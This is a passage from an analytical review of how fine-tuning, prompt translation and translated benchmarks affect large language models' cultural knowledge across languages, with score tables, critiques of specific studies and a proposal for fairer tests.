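| United States | 82.86 | 85.03 | 82.86 | 85.03 |
| Spain | 52.67 | 61.62 | 62.90 | 72.28 |
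| China | 62.66 | 66.46 | 60.13 | 55.70 |
| West Java | 37.55 | 45.20 | 28.60 | 25.11 |
| Assam | 42.56 | 47.38 | 16.56 | 13.42 |
| Northern Nigeria | 35.38 | 38.90 | 24.62 | 21.32 |
| Ethiopia | 40.68 | 44.70 | 4.24 | 1.69 |
| Average of all sixteen | 53.56 | 58.93 | 45.72 | 45.87 |
| Best minus worst | 47.48 | 46.13 | 78.62 | 83.34 |

With English questions, scores rose for every place. The average gain was 5.37 points, although Soegeng and colleagues report 5.03 in their text. The gap between cultures narrowed by only 1.35 points.

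With local-language questions, the average rose only slightly after fine-tuning, and the gap grew by 4.72 points. The rise came from the UK and the US, whose local language is English. Without them, the average fell from 40.69 to 40.48. Scores dropped in nine of the other fourteen places. Ethiopia's already low score fell by more than half when the questions were in Amharic, although fine-tuning improved its score on English questions.

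Soegeng and colleagues blame the losses on a shortage of data. Assam and West Java had one training example each and Azerbaijan had 13, so the model had almost no practice in Assamese, Sundanese or Azerbaijani. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold what a model learned earlier, so it can damage skills that the new examples do not exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. But scarcity does not fully explain the losses, because the model also lost 4.4 points in Chinese despite having 883 examples from China.

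### Where the English gain comes from

The number of examples made little difference to the gains in English. The US and the UK had no cultural examples, and together with Azerbaijan, Assam and West Java they gained 4.95 points on average. The other eleven places, which had nearly all the examples, gained 5.56. A single example cannot have taught Llama enough about Assam to raise its score by almost five points. Much of the improvement probably comes from a general change in how Llama answers, such as giving more definite replies that match BLEnD's lists, rather than from facts transferred from the local languages. That change can still be useful.

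An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, supports this view. When they chose references at random instead of by consistency, the English average still reached 55.86, a gain of 2.30 of the full method's 5.37 points. Soegeng and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the critiques. Choosing by consistency added the other 3.07 points in English but nothing in the local languages, where random choice scored 45.92 and the full method 45.87.

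Soegeng and colleagues also leave unclear how much of the training was in English. They divide the cultural examples into 981 labelled "En" and 4,026 labelled "Local" without defining the labels. If the labels refer to the language of training, four fifths of the examples were in local languages, yet it was the English scores that improved. If they refer to the stronger language, most of the training was in English, which fits the scores better. This second reading would also explain the large gains in Spanish, which would have had 558 training examples, far more than any other local language. But it would also mean that the consistency score ranked Amharic above English for 87 of the 91 questions about Ethiopia, although Llama scored 4% in Amharic and 41% in English on BLEnD.

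### Consistency and truth

A model can give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models science and trivia questions and compared each main answer with 15 more sampled answers to the same question. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same wrong thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors.

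Tan and colleagues then tested whether variation among the answers could separate wrong ones from right ones. They measured the chance that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Soegeng and colleagues used, the score on science questions was 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. On trivia, the scores were 0.92 and 0.52.

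None of these questions tested cultural knowledge, and Soegeng and colleagues' method has an easier task because it only has to find the better of two languages. However, the program that makes the vectors could skew the comparison if it handles Amharic poorly. It may place all Amharic answers close together, which would raise their consistency score regardless of Llama's cultural knowledge, and the formula does not correct for this.

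A second model could catch many repeated mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But models may share more mistakes about poorly documented cultures, and using a second model is less simple than having Llama teach itself.

Having a model judge its own answers carries a similar risk. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. The study concerns a different kind of consistency in a different field, but it gives another reason not to treat agreement as proof.

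Consistency is evidently somewhat informative, because selecting by it did better than random choice in English. A developer could have native speakers check a few hundred answers in each language to see how often the more consistent language gives the right answer, then use the method only where it works.

### Adapting prompts to the culture

Translated fine-tuning prompts, like translated web pages, keep their original subject matter. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting these prompts makes them more useful.

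The researchers collected 187,000 English prompts from real users and translated a different 10,000 into each of twelve European languages, from German and Spanish to Basque and Welsh. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the translations. One version only made the wording more natural. Two others built on that version, one by adapting the content to the local culture and the other by making the task harder. For a request about Thanksgiving dishes, the natural German version uses the German harvest festival *Erntedankfest*, while the adapted version is about Christmas in Germany. Gemma also answered all the prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on each version, adding the same general data each time.

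The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The culture-specific and culture-agnostic questions come from Global-MMLU and cover only English, German and Spanish. The local exams and the mathematics problems each cover eight languages.

| Fine-tuning prompts | Culture-specific | Culture-agnostic | Local exams | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 60.5 | 67.7 | 47.0 | 56.2 |
| More natural | 63.5 | 67.6 | 46.9 | 56.5 |
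| Culturally adapted | 67.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 66.0 |
| Harder | 66.6 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| Half adapted, half harder | 64.2 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 67.3 |

Cultural adaptation raised scores by 6.5 points on culture-specific questions and by 2.3 on culture-agnostic ones, as one would expect if local content helps. But making the prompts harder, without deliberately changing the culture, raised scores by 6.1 and 3.1 points respectively, and led to slightly higher scores than adaptation on the local exams. With only 200 questions of each kind, differences of a point or less between the two versions mean little.

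Other results also suggest that much of the benefit has nothing to do with culture. Adapted prompts raised mathematics scores by almost ten points, and raised the English score on Global-MMLU from 60.5% to 66.5% although none of the rewritten prompts were in English. The adapted prompts may have been better training material in general. More natural wording hardly changed the scores on local exams or mathematics, so translationese in the prompts was probably not the main problem. It helped more with creative writing, where GPT-4.1 as judge preferred the resulting model's texts to those of the translated-prompt model 64% of the time.

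Many of the adaptations were slight. Mora and colleagues prompted Gemma to change only references that would feel out of place and not to invent new ones. In a German question about the difference between Thai and ordinary ginger, for example, Gemma only specified that the ordinary ginger was the kind usually sold in the country's shops. A change like this can teach a model a custom only if Gemma includes the custom in its answer, which it can do only if it learned the custom in training.

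On the local exams, the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 19.8 to 27.4 points with adapted prompts. Croatian rose from 55.6% to 62.0% and Spanish from 54.4% to 61.3%, while Basque fell from 35.8% to 34.6%. The exams differ from language to language, so this gap is only a rough measure of the gap between cultures, but its growth shows that Croatian and Spanish benefited and Basque did not. Basque also had one of the lowest scores for translation quality. Mora and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the translator and on Gemma, and that it cannot start from scratch in a language that existing models hardly support.

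### Facts about local entities in many languages

Developers can also start from facts about a place instead of translating prompts from elsewhere. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that take both images and text. Its dataset, CulturalGround, has 22 million questions and answers in 39 languages about pictures of people, buildings, foods and other things from 42 countries.

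A program selected the items from the Wikidata database that were linked to a country, for example by a place of birth or a heritage listing. It collected photographs and filled in question templates written for each language, such as "Where was this person born?" Language models then made the wording more natural and added background, and models that process images removed pairs in which the photograph and text did not match. Because most items appear in several languages, a model fine-tuned on them can learn the same local fact in all of those languages.

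The researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Pangea-7B, on 13 million of these questions and 5 million from a separate multiple-choice set about the collected items to produce CulturalPangea. The average score across seven tests rose from 55.3 to 60.3. Much of that gain came from one test of recognising named people and things, where the score rose by 15.1 points. Scores on the other six rose by an average of 3.3 points.

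CulturalPangea also improved by 3.3 points on average in 17 languages and dialects outside the dataset. Scottish Gaelic gained 11.1 points, Assamese 10.4, Yoruba 4.3 and Filipino 0.4. Nyandwi and colleagues think that training on an item in several languages teaches the model to connect those languages. The two largest gains may be partly due to related languages in the dataset, Irish for Scottish Gaelic and Bengali for Assamese. Amharic, which is in the dataset, gained 5.3 points.

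A database of this kind records facts about people, things and places, but very little about what people do. In relative terms, scores rose by 11.5% on heritage and 9.2% on food, but by only 0.7% on festivals and 2.1% on religion. Nyandwi and colleagues note that the data leaves out social norms and implicit values, and that richer countries such as Japan tend to have more entries and pictures. The results also come from questions about images, where much of the task is recognising what is shown, such as a building, so gains in a text-only model could be smaller.

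### Forgetting

The usual way to guard against forgetting is to mix general examples into the new data. About a quarter of CulturalPangea's training examples were general ones from Pangea's earlier training. Its scores on two general multilingual tests fell by 2% to 3% early on, then recovered and ended higher than they started.

Fine-tuning without such a mix can substantially weaken a model's other abilities. Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, kept the 15% of examples labeled as cultural, and fine-tuned the small multilingual model Tiny Aya on them. Its mathematics score fell by 5.0 points and its Global-MMLU score by 1.6. Its score on a test of social norms rose by only 0.2, and its BLEnD score fell by 0.8. The translations repeated the same cultural content in each language, so they added no variety in the places the training data described.

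Keeping all the translated data and adding labels for features such as culture, place and subject worked better. The labels raised the score on social norms by 8.0 points compared with training on the same data without them, and left the mathematics score unchanged. The BLEnD score still fell by 1.0 point, so the labels did not supply missing facts.

Even training in a single language can improve one cultural skill and harm another. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on Arabic questions about culture brought only small, unreliable gains in understanding idioms. One of the two datasets also made both models built for Arabic worse at interpreting proverbs. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) fine-tuned three families of models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data. It found that the data features most closely linked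 to better scores varied by model, language and test, so an approach that works for Llama in Arabic may fail for Mistral in Japanese.

A quarter of Soegeng and colleagues' examples were also general, but these 1,668 examples came from the Aya Dataset, which covers more than 60 languages, so there were only a few for each language. When they checked for forgetting, they found an average loss of 0.85 points on a common-sense test in 30 languages and 1.42 points on Global-MMLU in 15. Neither test included Amharic, Hausa, Assamese, Sundanese or Azerbaijani, the languages with the least cultural training data. Feng and colleagues found no forgetting in CulFiT, but they checked general skills with common-sense and reasoning tests originally written in English. To find damage like that Soegeng and colleagues saw in Amharic, a developer has to test the model before and after fine-tuning in every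 language its users speak, including those with hardly any training examples.

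## What translation loses and how translated tests hide it

Both remedies pass text through a translator, either a separate system or the model itself, and translators make many of their mistakes on cultural content. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Chinese novel. The narrator's father said his son had been *bu ke jiu yao* since childhood. The idiom literally means "beyond saving by medicine" and is an ordinary way to call someone a hopeless case. A model translated the line as "I was raised without medicine, my mother said." The English is fluent, so a reader who cannot see the original has little reason to suspect a mistake.

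### One idiom in a prompt and in training text

Suppose a student asks in Chinese how to answer a father who calls him *bu ke jiu yao*, and the translator makes the same mistake.

1. The English prompt asks how to answer a father who raised his son without medicine.
2. The model gives reasonable advice about vaccinations and a check-up.
3. The translator turns this advice into good Chinese, and the student gets a fluent answer to a question he never asked.

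Only the first step, the translation into English, went wrong, so a more knowledgeable model would not help. Asking in several languages might not help either. If the system translates the English prompt into French, Hindi and Spanish, all four prompts contain the error, and their answers can outvote the answer to the Chinese original.

In training text, the same mistake gives a model a false detail about the narrator's childhood and no evidence of what the idiom means. Translation from English into Chinese causes a less visible loss, because "He's hopeless" can become correct, plain Chinese without the idiom. A similar loss may explain why the models that Idahl and colleagues trained on translations did poorly on Norwegian idioms.

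A back-translation check like the one in CulFiT would probably catch "raised without medicine", because the back-translated Chinese would be about a lack of drugs. The check is less likely to catch problems with word-for-word translations. In the Chinese counterpart of "speak of the devil", Cao Cao, a warlord of the late Han dynasty, arrives as soon as someone mentions him. A literal English version translates back perfectly, but most English readers would not understand it.

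### Terms that models translate well and badly

Yuan and colleagues built the CanMT benchmark from novels such as *Anna Karenina*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Don Quixote*, with professional translations for comparison. It has 1,470 sentence pairs in 12 directions among English, Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-5-nano rated the machine translations from 1 to 7. Its ratings agreed only moderately with those of professional annotators, but about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

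| Kind of term | Example | Accuracy in context | Adaptation for new readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and nature | Yellowstone | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations | NASA | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Objects | Cowboy hat | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Customs | Halloween | 4.58 | 4.83 |
| Idioms, proverbs and wordplay | "No pain, no gain" | 4.39 | 4.73 |

Places are the easiest to translate because most have an established name in each language. The everyday topics BLEnD covers, such as food and holidays, mostly involve objects and customs, which are in the lower half of the table.

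Scores varied more by translator than by kind of term. Grok-4.1 averaged 5.18 and Google Translate 4.50. The 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB scored 3.10, the lowest of 22 systems, and Wang, Lu and colleagues used an even smaller NLLB model to produce the TransWebEdu training corpus. Small translators are affordable for trillions of tokens, so translated training text is likely to render cultural terms worse than a prompt translated by a strong model.

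Models also mistranslated some terms they seemed to know. Yuan and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions about the best translation of each term. Qwen2.5-72B's translations averaged 5.11 for accuracy when it had chosen correctly and 4.52 when it had not. But in a sentence about women's stubbornness, one model picked "stubbornness" as the meaning of *xinyan* (literally "heart-eye") and still wrote "Women are all heart-eyed".

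Part of this gap may come from the test, since recognising a translation among four options is easier than producing one, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A two-stage procedure that uses the model's knowledge of the term to guide the translation raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on known terms from 4.89 to 5.21, but did not help Llama 3 8B.

Without instructions, models tend to translate literally. Asking GPT-4o for a version that reads naturally raised its naturalness score from 4.61 to 4.94 but lowered its fidelity score from 5.10 to 4.94. Fidelity matters more for factual questions, because a changed detail can change the answer. Natural wording is more valuable in training text, from which a model also learns how people write.

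### Native speakers' ratings

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) used human raters instead of a model to judge translations out of English, the usual direction for training data. Seven models translated five American marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language rated the results from 0 to 3. They also rated 25 phrases from the emails separately, which gave 13,125 phrase ratings. Models often translated the pun "will you brie mine?" as "be my cheese", which gave the paper its title.

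Holiday references averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, while idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. The idiom average is probably too high, because it excludes phrases left in English, and models left idioms in English more often than anything else. There were only four idioms and four puns, and raters agreed least about the puns. Whole emails averaged 1.68. GPT-5 scored highest, at 2.10, while Aya Expanse 8B scored 1.09 overall and about 0.15 in both Swahili and Urdu.

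### Content about the United States

A sentence can also be harder to translate because of the place it is about. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivar* using FLORES, a standard translation test whose sentences were all originally written in English. They chose 200 sentences that mention people, places or organisations. GPT-5.5 moved each one to a new setting while keeping its structure, and a person who knew the place and both languages corrected the result. The resulting benchmark has 27 combinations of language and place, and 32 open models translated all of it into English.

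The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its wording with a reference translation. Most changes of setting moved the average score by less than two points. For Chinese, Chen and colleagues tried four settings, and in three of them a Chinese speaker counted the errors made by ten of the models.

| Setting of the Chinese sentences | Change in BLEU from the original test | Errors | Errors in spelling Chinese names |
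|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.92 | 199 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | −1.03 | 279 | 0 |
| China | −1.51 | 277 | 54 |
| Singapore | −4.29 | not counted | not counted |

Models translated Chinese sentences about the US better than Chinese sentences about China. Mistakes in spelling Chinese names in Latin letters account for 54 of the 78 extra errors in the China set. British content had no such names but produced as many errors as Chinese content, partly because of pounds and other British units. This suggests that the advantage is specific to American content and doesn't extend to Western content in general.

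The evidence from Hindi is weaker. Sentences about the US improved by 1.38 BLEU points and sentences about India by 1.00, but a second, letter-based measure rose for the US and fell for India. Each setting also had only one annotator, whose choices may have made the sentences easier or harder. If the pattern holds, translating a prompt into English is most reliable for questions about the country that models already cover best.

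### What a translated English test measures

Developers often test multilingual models with translations of MMLU, an English collection of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. They marked 792 (28%) as culture-sensitive, meaning that the answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and technology.

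Singh and colleagues sometimes describe the whole 28% as Western knowledge, which slightly overstates their figures. They labeled 86.5% of the culture labels as Western, and 84.9% of the region labels were for North America or Europe, so roughly 24% of the sample needed Western knowledge. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture concerned the United States. The sample took the same number of questions from large and small subjects, so the 28% gives every subject equal weight.

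A translated MMLU keeps the same questions, so a Yoruba version still tests knowledge of American law and history. African culture received 1.1% of the culture labels, or about four questions in the sample.

Suppose that training on translated English pages raises a model's Yoruba score by 10 points on all the questions except those four, where its score stays the same. Its overall score rises by 9.99 points. If another model goes from getting all four wrong to getting all four right, with no other change, its score rises by 0.14 points. The first gain is real and may help Yoruba speakers with schoolwork, but better knowledge of African culture would barely change the test score.

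Most of the culture-sensitive questions are about the United States, so reporting them separately does not solve this problem. Mora and colleagues used such questions to test their adapted prompts, so the gain they found in German or Spanish is poor evidence of more knowledge about Germany or Spain.

Style can add a second advantage. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culture-sensitive questions in three languages. Models generally did better on the human versions in French, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did clearly better on the machine versions in Yoruba. They suggest that these two models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so the machine's wording was more familiar. They did not test this explanation. Machine translations may also have helped by staying closer to the English originals, which the models could have seen. Idahl and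 colleagues' similarity analysis also leaves the roles of style and content uncertain.

Models can also overfit to a public test. On Cultivar, Aya Expanse 8B and the translation model Seed-X lost 8.9 and 9.7 BLEU points when the sentences moved to new settings, while the average loss across all models was 0.5. Chen and colleagues suspect that the two models overfitted to FLORES, but neither reproduced the old sentences word for word, so there is no direct evidence of memorisation.

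Singh and colleagues also found that the culture-sensitive questions change the ranking of models. They ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions and then on each part. On the culture-agnostic part, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the culture-sensitive part.

Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the question sets. The culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking, and the smaller culture-sensitive set gives noisier scores. Singh and colleagues report that results still varied more on the culture-sensitive questions in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind. The shifts in rank are modest, at about half a place per model.

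### Questions from local sources

An alternative is to collect questions that people have already written for local use. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, did so with exams in 44 languages. The successor by Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), *INCLUDE-2.0*, has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, from school exams, professional certificates and tests such as those for driving licences. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types:

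- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that depend on the country, such as the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions are about a place but have well-documented answers, such as the date of a major battle.
- Region-embedded questions depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a folk instrument.

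Human annotators chose the same type as GPT-5.5 for 76% of the questions they checked. The four strongest models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, so a model that scores well on famous facts about a country may not know the less famous ones.

The English versions make it possible to estimate how much is lost in translation. The last column shows how much more a model's score fell on region-embedded questions than on region-agnostic ones when the questions were in English.

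| Model | Agnostic, original | Agnostic, English | Embedded, original | Embedded, English | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 7.9 |

Gemini lost 5.6 points in English even on questions that need no regional knowledge. Poor translations could explain this, since people did not check them all, or some of the original exams may have been in Gemini's training data. Both the regional and non-regional questions were first written in the local language, unlike in *The Masked Advantage*, where the culture-agnostic ones began in English. Subtracting the non-regional loss from the regional loss therefore removes some of the damage from translation instead of adding to it. The remaining 5 to 8 points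 are decent evidence that strong models recall local knowledge better in the local language. They may still overstate the effect, because questions about things like folk instruments are harder to translate than questions about equations.

Weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.4 on region-embedded questions in English and 29.5 in the original languages. Guessing would score 25 in either case.

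On 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either language, so translating the prompt is unlikely to fix these errors. Among countries with many questions, the share of such questions was highest in Ghana and Nigeria.

Exams are still an imperfect test of cultural knowledge. They cover what schools and licensing offices consider important, which may not include what families eat at a festival.

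Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) instead had native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese write 1,055 new reasoning problems for *MultiNRC*. One French puzzle depends on hearing *marre tôt* ("fed up early") as *marteau* ("hammer"). Fabbri and colleagues could not make reliable English versions of the questions about wordplay and grammar, which make up 45% of the set. A test translated from English could not contain such questions.

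People translated the rest into English. Translating the prompt helped much more with mathematics problems that had a cultural element, such as an old unit of measurement, than with questions about customs and traditions. On the mathematics problems, the average score rose by 19.1 points for Spanish and 12.5 for Chinese, but only 1.0 for French. On the customs questions, it rose by 3.5 for Spanish and 1.4 for Chinese and fell by 5.0 for French.

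Even the gains in mathematics may be overstated. Fabbri and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five models had failed in the original language. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the models would probably have done better on a second attempt, whatever the wording. This selection also makes the top score of 49%, from OpenAI's o3-pro in mid-2025, a poor estimate of general ability.

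### The case for translated tests

Translated tests make it possible to compare a model's performance on the same questions in different languages. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in Swahili, the difficulty of the question cannot be the reason. Scores on local exams cannot be compared this way because the exams differ in difficulty. Translation also provides tests for languages that do not yet have their own.

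Human review improves translated tests. Professional and volunteer reviewers of Global-MMLU changed 36.9% of the machine translations they examined. They could correct a mistranslated legal term, but they were not asked to replace questions about American law with questions about Nigerian law.

Unsuitable content matters less when a test is used to rank systems on a general skill. Chen and colleagues found that the 32 models ranked almost identically on the original and relocated sentences, with correlations of at least 0.93 in every setting. The old test was therefore good enough for choosing a translation system. But even a reliable ranking of translation systems does not measure what a model knows about Ghana or show whether the gap between cultures has shrunk.

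### What a fair test would include

A fair test of either remedy would start with questions that local people write in their own language about their daily life. The same people would also write culture-agnostic questions, so that both sets would be translated in the same direction. BLEnD has questions of the first kind, and INCLUDE-2.0 has culture-agnostic exam questions.

Bilingual speakers would check the English versions. Translating the questions into English and back, then asking them again, would give a rough measure of the damage from translation.

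For the prompt remedy, the test would further need:

- versions with and without the name of the country;
- written answers in the user's language, which local people would judge after any translation back;
- a comparison with the same number of calls in one language, if the remedy uses several.

For the training remedy, it would need:

- a control model with the same amount of extra training on native text, filtered equally strictly where enough text exists;
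- scores in English and in the local language, before and after training;
- new questions that appear in neither the training text nor its English sources.

Both would need results for each culture and enough questions to detect a change. If a share d of the answers changes between right and wrong after the remedy, the standard error of the change in a culture's score is about

√(d / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 500 questions per culture, as in BLEnD, and a fifth of the answers changing, this is 2.0 points. The change in the gap between two cultures involves both errors, so its standard error is 2.8 points, and chance alone could easily produce a change of up to 5.5 points. By this estimate, the gap changes of one to five points after the fine-tuning in CulFiT and *Cross-Lingual Consensus* could all be noise. With 2,000 questions per culture, a change of about three points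 would be large enough to detect.
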